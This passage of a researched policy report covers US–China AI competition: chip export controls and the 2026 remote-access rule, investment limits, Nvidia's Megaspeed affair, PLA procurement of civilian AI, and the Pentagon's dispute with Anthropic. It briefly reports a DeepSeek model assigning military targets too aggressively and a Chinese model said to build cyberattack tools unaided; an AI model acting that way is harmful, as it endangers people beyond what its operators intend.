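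Beijing had done at least as much as Washington to limit the trade. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Permission to sell therefore did little to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology, as Lutnick intended.

### The November 2026 limits on renting chips

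Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in other countries. The existing controls covered physical shipments, so a Chinese developer could train a model in Malaysia on chips that it could not legally import. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits.

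| What a Chinese company wants | Before 2026 | From January 2026 | From November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips in China | Presumed refusal | Presumed refusal | Presumed refusal |
| H200s in China | Presumed refusal | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review |
| H200s for its own data centre abroad | Presumed refusal | Presumed refusal | Presumed refusal |
| Large numbers of rented chips abroad | No licence needed | No licence needed | The data centre needs a licence |

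The licence requirement applies to data centres anywhere that provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An H200 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold if the total is simply the sum of the chips' ratings. Chinese hyperscalers rent far more, with hundreds of thousands of graphics processors from Western cloud companies. Computing for the recommendation systems of shops and social media is exempt, which should help companies such as ByteDance.

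The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if exporters file reports. The rule gives foreign factories fewer ways to show that they are allowed to make advanced chips for unapproved designers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

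Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, but companies reacted well before that. Z.AI, the name Zhipu uses abroad, has reported falling behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which cites Reuters. Moonshot warned that losing rented capacity could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Both companies have an interest in blaming American rules for slow progress.

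Moonshot's prediction would matter a good deal if it came true. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 52 days behind the closed models when it became available to customers. If no other company released a better open model, the gap would grow to about eight months before Moonshot's next release on a six-month cycle, or about 14 months on a yearly one. The 14-month gap would fall within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants. But other Chinese developers also release models, and some depend less on rented chips than others.

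Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, three of China's largest technology companies, are revising their chip budgets, according to four people familiar with the plans. Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Chinese suppliers may now get up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its own unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself. None of the three has decided how much to move because they don't know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

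The sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow and Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Rhodium forecast 39% growth in Chinese spending in 2027, but it did so before the rule, so that figure now looks doubtful.

### Whether controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance

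Chan, the Brookings fellow, told the House committee that controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer term. He says the industry's ambitions long predate the controls. China founded its largest chipmakers in the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. But he thinks the restrictions of Trump's first term and the 2022 and 2023 controls made self-sufficiency a priority for the whole state.

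Market share is the most quoted evidence of Chinese progress in AI chips. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41%. That change overstates Chinese progress, because a ban raises the local share even if local factories make no more chips. For example, if Nvidia sells 90 chips and Chinese firms sell 10, cutting Nvidia's sales to 15 raises the Chinese share from 10% to 40%.

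Production plans are better evidence, and they show growth. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, plans to deliver 500,000. Chinese factories aim to increase output of advanced chips fivefold in one or two years. Software is improving too, and Huawei's new chips are easier to use for developers who have written programs for Nvidia's.

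These plans depend on machines China cannot yet make or buy. American pressure has kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Chinese factories instead use older machines and expose each layer several times, so more chips come out faulty and each good one costs more. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

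The limits on chips and on machines therefore have different effects. When Tencent cannot rent Nvidia chips, it orders more from Huawei. Huawei already sells everything it can make, so the extra orders cannot add much output next year, but they can raise prices and give Huawei and its suppliers the money and steady customers to expand later. The November rule also cuts Chinese designers off from some of the foreign factories they used. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, suspended some of their orders and steered them towards much older processes.

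For the next year or two, the export controls will probably deprive China of more computing power than they help it gain. How long that lasts depends mainly on chipmaking machines. If Chinese factories reach their fivefold target without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the controls will have delayed China for less time than their supporters hope, and Nvidia will have lost a large market.

Beijing's limits on H200 imports show that it can refuse American chips, which weakens the argument that America could slow China's chip industry by selling chips to China. Earlier American bans may have made Beijing distrust American supplies, but lifting a ban now would not quickly restore that trust. Washington's policy changes probably deepened the distrust, since Chinese buyers could get H20s in March 2025 but not in May.

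### Limits on investment

In August 2023, after the American controls on chips, President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. The official reason was that American investors bring contacts, management advice and credibility as well as money, which could help China develop technology for its armed forces and intelligence services.

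The Treasury's rule took effect in January 2025. It bans investment in a Chinese developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, or 10²⁴ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also bans investment in AI designed only for military use, whatever its size. Investors must report deals involving models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Congress wrote the restrictions into law in December 2025 and told the Treasury to extend them to more technologies.

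There is little evidence that the rule had a large effect on Chinese funding. Venture investment in Chinese AI companies peaked in 2021, well before the rule, which therefore cannot explain the whole fall since then. In the first eight months of 2026, with the rule in force, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 20 times as much as in all of 2025. The rule may have changed who supplied the money more than how much the companies raised.

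The rule also has a large exception: Americans may generally buy shares that trade on a stock exchange. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a year after the rule began. An American venture fund could not have financed the training of a very large Zhipu model, but Americans could buy Zhipu's shares once they were trading. The exception makes some sense if the government is mainly worried about investors' advice and contacts, which people buying shares on an exchange rarely provide, but less if it is worried about the money itself.

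The Chinese state also has money to replace American venture capital. Chan describes a new $138 billion national venture fund, with AI for robots and other machines among its main targets. State money may come with more political direction than American money did, so limits on American investors could leave Chinese developers closer to their government.

China also restricts deals with American companies. Manus, a startup that makes an AI agent, began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. The American venture firm Benchmark had invested in it that spring, and the Treasury reportedly asked whether the investment came under its new rule. In December, Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on technology exports and foreign investment. Beijing later demanded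 that Meta undo the purchase.

Manus had moved to a third country, which many Chinese founders hoped would satisfy both governments. Beijing's demand to undo the sale suggests that it still regards technology developed in China as Chinese after the company leaves. Such a sale is difficult to undo because Meta's engineers will still know what they have seen, even if Meta returns the shares. The demand is probably most effective as a warning to other founders, who may now raise money in Hong Kong or from the state instead of selling to an American company.

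### From deregulation to the White House Accord

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 used the race as a reason to remove rules. It told federal agencies to find regulations that held AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send federal money. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

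The plan also contained some controls. It called for government tests of frontier models for national security risks and proposed using features built into chips to check their location. It also aimed to stop adversaries from exploiting American innovations. Phenomenal World points out that this aim is hard to reconcile with selling China enough chips to make it dependent.

The plan did not stop states from regulating. Two months later, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The administration's approach had its clearest effect at the federal level, where no binding safety law replaced the Biden rules that Trump had revoked.

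In May 2026 the administration reportedly postponed an order on AI safety. The delay is only weak evidence that fear of falling behind blocks safety rules, because governments postpone orders for many reasons. Only a month later, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model.

The strongest evidence against that view is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

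The government would not have asked for these commitments if it believed that any supervision would hand the race to China. But they are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Their effect will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. An auditor who can test a company's strongest internal models could find the problems that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI described to Mills, while one who only reads policies probably could not. Another concern is that the companies have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due.

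Talk of a race can also make politicians want more supervision of companies. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, saying on 3 December that "losing this race is not an option" and asking in the same statement whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". His Democratic counterpart, Elizabeth Warren, wanted to rein in AI development more generally but agreed with him about keeping chips from China.

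### The government's stake in Intel

Intel is the largest American company that both designs advanced processors and makes them in its own factories. In early August 2025 Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over investments in Chinese companies. Tan replied that he had always kept to high legal and ethical standards, and he met Trump a few days later. On 22 August the government agreed to take almost 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion.

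The government paid for its stake in Intel mostly with money that the company had already expected to receive. About $5.7 billion came from grants awarded under a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the government. The administration argued that taxpayers should get a share in return and that the country needed to make advanced chips at home. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions.

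Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel the month after the government took its stake. Intel warned investors that having the government as a shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, which made up about three quarters of its revenue. The government's stake may help keep an American chipmaker in business, but it is hard to know how much, because Intel would have received most of the money anyway. The stake also ties Intel to other parts of American policy, because decisions on export controls or on a competitor's licence can affect the value of the government's own shares.

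### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia's case began with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that uses Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to provide computing power to Chinese customers. American officials suspect the company of diverting chips to China, but it denies wrongdoing. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal inquiry.

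In the second week of November 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang does not believe she is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). On 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated him, citing government input that his return posed no risk to national security.

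*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. During the Senate hearing, Trump posted that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should carry on if it found nothing important.

At the hearing on 3 December, Huang accepted for the first time that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia had long denied it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang also told senators that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look at some of the chips in its data centres.

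Who was responsible remains in dispute. Huang says that Nvidia followed export rules but cannot control chips after computer makers buy and resell them. Warren accused him of lying to justify sales to China. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but its inquiry into Megaspeed and the congressional investigations continue. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

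Officials also disagree about the government's own role. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China and said he understood both sides. If Lutnick did delay for that reason, diplomacy weakened the controls in this case, whatever effect Nvidia's lobbying had.

### What depending on a few companies does to policy

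Policy that depends on a few company leaders' access to government can change as quickly as that access does. Huang lobbied before the government allowed exports of the H20 and the H200, but Trump had also just met Xi before the H200 decision, so it is difficult to separate Huang's influence from the president's wish for good relations with China. Access also does not guarantee success. Amodei publicly opposed the H200 decision but did not stop it.

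The November rule, which came out within days of Huang's resignation, suggests that influence can also disappear quickly. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported on 12 November that officials were already finishing the rule and that it could help the department answer its critics, so the scandal may have sped up the rule without causing it. Commerce did not write the rule, and BIS published the text "at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan was unprecedented in their experience.

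The government also relies on companies for information it needs to enforce its rules. Nvidia knows its direct customers better than Commerce does, but it makes money by selling to them. When Commerce investigated Megaspeed, it had to ask Nvidia for the records. Even an honest company has less reason than an investigator to look for sales that should not have happened. Huang testified that Nvidia was learning about some of Megaspeed's affiliates from the press.

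The US government now also earns money from some of these sales. It charges a 25% tariff on Nvidia's H200s when they pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter would have brought in about $600 million. That is tiny beside federal revenue and unlikely to decide policy alone, but it gives the government a financial reason to approve exports it once refused on security grounds.

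Companies also depend on the government. Nvidia needs licences, and its customers need permits and power. While Huang was away, the company appointed its first board chair, Harvey Jones, who said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A company in that position may agree to voluntary audits, or to sell shares to the state, partly to keep officials friendly. Such agreements let the government act without passing a law, but a later president can drop these arrangements just as easily, and smaller companies outside the negotiations have little say in the terms.

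Some members of Congress want to make the controls less dependent on such relationships. Senate bills would let Congress review licences for advanced chips sold to China and have the Commerce Department track chips after export. Tracking would give officials their own evidence, so they would depend less on what Nvidia knows or chooses to look for. Congressional review would make it harder to change the policy through a single White House meeting, though companies could also lobby members of Congress.

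## How China draws on civilian AI for its armed forces

American export controls are meant to keep advanced chips from helping China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), but the main Chinese buyers are civilian companies. How much the chips help the PLA therefore depends largely on how easily it can use what those companies build. China's leaders have tried for decades to make that easier, and the PLA's published purchases show part of the result.

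### From civil-military integration to fusion

For most of its history the PLA relied on a few state-owned conglomerates. Only they could compete for most major weapons contracts, and the government usually dealt with one supplier at a time, so they had little reason to become efficient. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping began encouraging them to make civilian goods as well, a policy called civil-military integration.

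Military-civil fusion dates from 2007, under President Hu Jintao, according to the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). As well as moving military technology into civilian use, the policy brings civilian technology into the armed forces by opening military work to civilian companies and universities and making the defense conglomerates compete with them.

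Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 he set up a central commission to direct it and became its chairman. Civilian ministries and the PLA do not take orders from each other, so a commission under Xi could settle disputes between them.

Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public. Xi speaks instead of an "integrated national strategic system", but McFaul and colleagues find that the goals for the arms industry have not changed, so counting mentions of the old phrase would be a poor way to measure the policy. They do not know why the wording changed, but it may be because the US government had begun to cite fusion as grounds for sanctions and visa bans.

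### How civilian technology reaches the PLA

The PLA acquires civilian AI most directly through ordinary purchases. A military unit posts a request on the PLA's procurement website, companies bid, and the unit publishes a notice naming the winner and usually the price. Many requests offer little money and allow only three to six months for the work. Companies still have reason to bid, because a successful public contract can lead to unpublished ones with higher profit margins than civilian work. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies, and The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* mentions tax incentives for companies that adapt civilian products.

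Universities are a second source of technology. Seven of them, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, have worked closely with the PLA for decades. Others are civilian institutions that do some military work. Tsinghua University, one of China's best, announced a laboratory for military-civil fusion in 2017, has cooperation agreements with two state-owned missile makers, and won a PLA contract for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Foreign partners cannot easily tell which universities do such work. Of the 51 universities that won at least two AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, 22 had a low or medium risk rating, or none, in an Australian register of Chinese universities' defence ties.

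China's 2017 AI plan called for common military and civilian technical standards and shared research facilities. Common standards make it easier for the PLA to run commercial software without rebuilding it. The PLA has also asked for systems that combine its own sensor readings with outside data, including news reports, ships' location broadcasts and images from commercial and even foreign satellites.

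Some data centres may also serve both civilian and military users. Strider and SCSP (2025), an American intelligence company and a think tank, studied 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and found that at least 88 had documented ties to the PLA, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. These ties do not show that any particular data centre does military work.

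State investment can help a startup become an arms supplier. A former deputy director at a state-owned aircraft design institute founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. The company later sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden is one of the first companies outside the state sector known to have supplied the PLA with a complete weapons system. Leading AI model developers also have state investors and subsidised computing power, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, but such support is common in industries with no military purpose.

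Finally, the state can compel help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep its secrets. An earlier law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* concludes that the Communist Party may obtain data from any company based in China. According to AP's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security cited a similar risk when it ordered federal civilian agencies in July 2026 to remove DeepSeek's products. It published the order in October.

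These laws make it hard for a company to refuse a request, and outsiders would rarely learn of one. They are better suited to obtaining data than to making engineers build good military software, which takes months of cooperation.

### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese military doctrine describes modernisation as three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave the PLA modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatisation connected them through data networks. Intelligentisation adds AI to analyse the data, speed up decisions and control unmanned weapons. The doctrine also calls for paralysing an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command posts. AI could help by finding these targets in large amounts of data and sending their locations to a weapon before the targets move.

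*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. None was for a major weapons system. Many concerned areas where the United States is strong, especially submarines and satellites, both of which would matter in a war over Taiwan. The PLA asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar, track satellites and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also asked for a library of deepfakes, or realistic fake images and recordings, drawing on material in at least ten languages.

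Other requests were more routine, such as forecasting fog at sea, translating Ukrainian documents and checking phones for signs of gambling. The number of military AI projects is therefore a poor guide to how many would affect a battle.

The PLA may also want AI because it doubts its own officers' judgement. In January 2026 China announced investigations of two of its most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. That left the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, with only Xi and a career disciplinary officer who has never led troops in the field. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines can make up for their weaknesses.

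The PLA's official position is that human commanders have final authority over AI. Lim found 153 articles in the PLA's newspaper that said this in 2025, up from 45 in 2018. Articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share that affirmed human authority rose slightly. Lim notes that the newspaper shows what the institution has authorised, not what officers believe. Human approval would also be a weaker safeguard if the people giving it had little command experience and relied on the software's advice.

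### What the contracts show

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. Their broad definition of AI included drones, data systems and virtual reality as well as language models. The 2,090 notices that gave a price added up to $535.5 million, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. This excludes secret contracts, so the true total is larger.

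Some 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more.

| Type of supplier | Number with at least two contracts | Known value of their contracts | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

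Companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about 26% of the known value. State-owned companies won 63%. The China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radar and command systems, led with 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital was the most successful company outside the state sector, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation.

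The table makes the line between state and private companies look clearer than it is. The researchers relied on what companies reported about themselves, and some of those 243 companies almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state. Tengden is one of the 243 despite its government investors.

Private companies seem to compete well when they are allowed to bid. They won 61% of the contracts where they were listed as bidders, compared with 63% for state-owned companies. But the notices list only the three most competitive bids, so companies that lost badly do not appear. The comparison also leaves out weapons contracts that private companies could not bid for.

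The PLA's AI purchases are growing moderately. The PLA published 1,249 AI award notices between May and December 2024, about 20% more than in the same months of 2023. An older CSET study found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, but it used a different sample, so the two counts can't be compared to measure growth in between.

Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests does not give the share of requests that succeed, because one project can produce several requests and some winners may never be made public.

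### Commercial models in military use

Since early 2025, China's military has increasingly named particular commercial models in its procurement requests. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools in six months of 2025. It also found that private companies had won most of the contracts. Reuters reviewed a separate set of records that year and found a dozen tenders indicating the use of DeepSeek but only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. By May 2026, the military was seeking DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax for a single project, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an article on the House committees' investigation.

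A unit may never receive a system it requested, even after a supplier has signed a contract to provide it. The table therefore sorts the public evidence by how close it comes to showing that soldiers use a system.

| Stage | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Request | In July 2026 the PLA wanted DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, to support "intelligent attack" | Whether anyone supplied it |
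| Contract | In 2025 Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company, had won one of the largest contracts linked to DeepSeek | How well the equipment works and which units use it |
| Demonstration | In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered support vehicle that drives itself at 50 kilometres an hour | How many exist and whether units have them |
| Reported use | A senior aircraft designer said in 2025 that his team used DeepSeek in its research | How much it helps |
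| Live military operation | The House committees identified none involving DeepSeek | Whether secret operations have used it |

Reports of impressive results also warrant caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours for the same task. Reuters could not verify this, and speed alone does not show that the assessments were accurate or useful. The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese military researchers who found that one DeepSeek model was too large for small unmanned vehicles and that a more compact one sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

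The PLA can run an open-weight model on a closed network without the developer's help, as the May 2026 project required. A military request that names a Moonshot or Alibaba model therefore does not show that the company works for the PLA. The same is true of American companies whose models appear in Chinese military work. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese military researchers trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that Chinese military intelligence tools have very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI.

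The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. From these visits the committees inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact, but they did not say what was discussed. An American developer cited by the committees says Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. That could make the company valuable to a cyber unit, though the unit could have downloaded the model without visiting.

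### Whether fusion works

People who call every Chinese AI company a military asset can mean that the state could call on any of them, or that they all already serve the PLA. China's laws support the first claim. If the second were true, we would expect most leading developers to hold military contracts or adapt their models for the PLA, and the PLA to receive better versions than the public does.

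The public records do not show this. The private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues describe mostly specialise in areas such as drones, satellite data and combat simulation, and few are known for frontier models. Only about a tenth of the organisations in Strider and SCSP's data centre study had the ties they looked for. Secret contracts could conceal more, but the people who make the claim cannot see those contracts either.

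Sceptics think military-civil fusion is mostly an aspiration, held back by secrecy rules, entrenched state firms and poor data. If they are right, state-owned companies will keep the large contracts, and private companies will win small trials that rarely lead to working equipment.

The contract values fit the first part of that prediction. Secrecy is also an obstacle, because developers cannot easily see and correct a model's mistakes when it runs on a closed military network. Many requests also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes new companies. Shanxi 100 Trust could compete for secret work because it had clearance, but the PLA later barred it from procurement for a year for submitting false bidding documents.

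The PLA may find it harder to get data than models. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the PLA has little recent combat data, and a commercial model trained on websites and computer code cannot supply it. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied were for collecting and storing basic data, such as records of ocean noise, which suggests that the PLA did not yet have all the data it needed.

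CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles by Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics, and finds that many of the writers worried about being behind the United States. But the articles date from 2020 to 2022, before DeepSeek became widely available and before the contracts in McFaul and colleagues' study.

The sceptics' view is harder to reconcile with the 243 non-state companies that won at least two contracts each, or with Tengden's sale of a combat drone. Fusion seems to work fairly well for software, drones and components, while state-owned companies still dominate larger projects. Open-weight models also weaken part of the sceptics' case, because the PLA can get a good general-purpose model even if its relations with private companies are poor.

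Neither side has good evidence about how much of this technology works in military units. Many of the projects requested in 2023 and 2024 had deadlines of less than a year, so successful ones should by now have led to larger orders. Researchers could check whether the same units bought more from the same suppliers. Contracts for maintenance or training would be stronger evidence, because they usually show that a unit has the system. But some follow-on contracts are secret, so the lack of a published order would not prove that a trial failed.

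## How the United States draws on commercial AI, and what the two strategies imply

The American armed forces also depend on civilian companies for AI. The most capable models belong to private companies that earn most of their money from other customers, so the defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has to buy them on terms the companies will accept. In 2026 the department tried to change those terms, and one of its main suppliers refused.

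### How the Pentagon buys AI

The Defense Innovation Unit, which opened in Silicon Valley in 2015, looks for commercial products that could solve military problems. It posts a short description of a problem, invites brief proposals and aims to sign a prototype agreement within about three months. These agreements are exempt from most of the usual contracting rules, and a successful prototype can go into production without another competition. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for the military's cloud computing orders under a shared contract worth up to $9 billion.

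The US Defense Department gets AI models directly from developers or through other contractors. In mid-2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The armed forces also gained access to Anthropic's model, Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines images and sensor data to help officers find targets. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its three million staff access to commercial models.

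Some newer defence companies take on more of the financial risk. Anduril, a drone maker founded in 2017, develops weapons with investors' money and then offers them for sale, whereas the government has usually paid older contractors to develop what it ordered. The newer companies can also win large deals. In 2025 the Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software over ten years.

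### The 2027 budget request

In April 2026 the Department of War asked Congress for $102.5 billion for technology and autonomy in fiscal year 2027, out of a total request of $1.45 trillion (*Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview*, 2026).

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| AI computing infrastructure, much of it government-owned | $46.0 billion |
| Buying drones for air, land and sea | $16.9 billion |
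| Defences against drones at more than 250 sites | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying drone units in wartime | $13.5 billion |
| Software that lets drones work together | $4.5 billion |
| People, training and exercises | $4.3 billion |
| "AI-enabled deterrence", with secret details | $2.4 billion |
| Extra money for the projects in the AI strategy | $0.5 billion |

Only about half of this total would pay for AI computing and software. The total also excludes any AI spending elsewhere in the budget, so it is a poor measure of American spending on military AI. The total is far larger than the value of the PLA's published AI contracts, but those leave out secret purchases.

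Most of the drone money is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a higher figure for drones because it includes other programmes. All of the $102.5 billion is mandatory funding, outside the annual defence budget. The department was counting on Congress to pass a separate reconciliation bill, a plan Breaking Defense (2026) called a bet.

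The $46 billion for computing is about 6% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026, so the armed forces would rely heavily on private investment even if they received the full amount.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its current AI strategy on 9 January in a six-page memo from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. He wants an "AI-first" force and repeatedly calls military AI a race, though he does not name China. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A board meets monthly to waive rules that Congress has not written into law. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and lists testing and certification problems among the "blockers" to remove.

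Seven projects are meant to show the rest of the department how to work faster, and each had six months to demonstrate a first result. One pairs elite units with technology companies to try new ways of fighting with AI. Another develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A third aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years".

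Congress limits what the department can do. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* compares Hegseth's demands for speed with binding requirements in the 2026 defence act, which the board cannot waive. The main rule on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it is weaker because it is a department directive, which a defence secretary can change without Congress.

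The memo also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Companies would then have no say over which lawful operations their models were used for.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had been negotiating over this demand since autumn 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Judge Rita Lin describes what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Both limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could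 neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of the model. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing industry for national defence, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

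Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. A day later the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who had just described Anthropic as hostile, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

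Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no proper chance to respond. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. By the time of the August ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott the company, but she left the department free to choose its suppliers.

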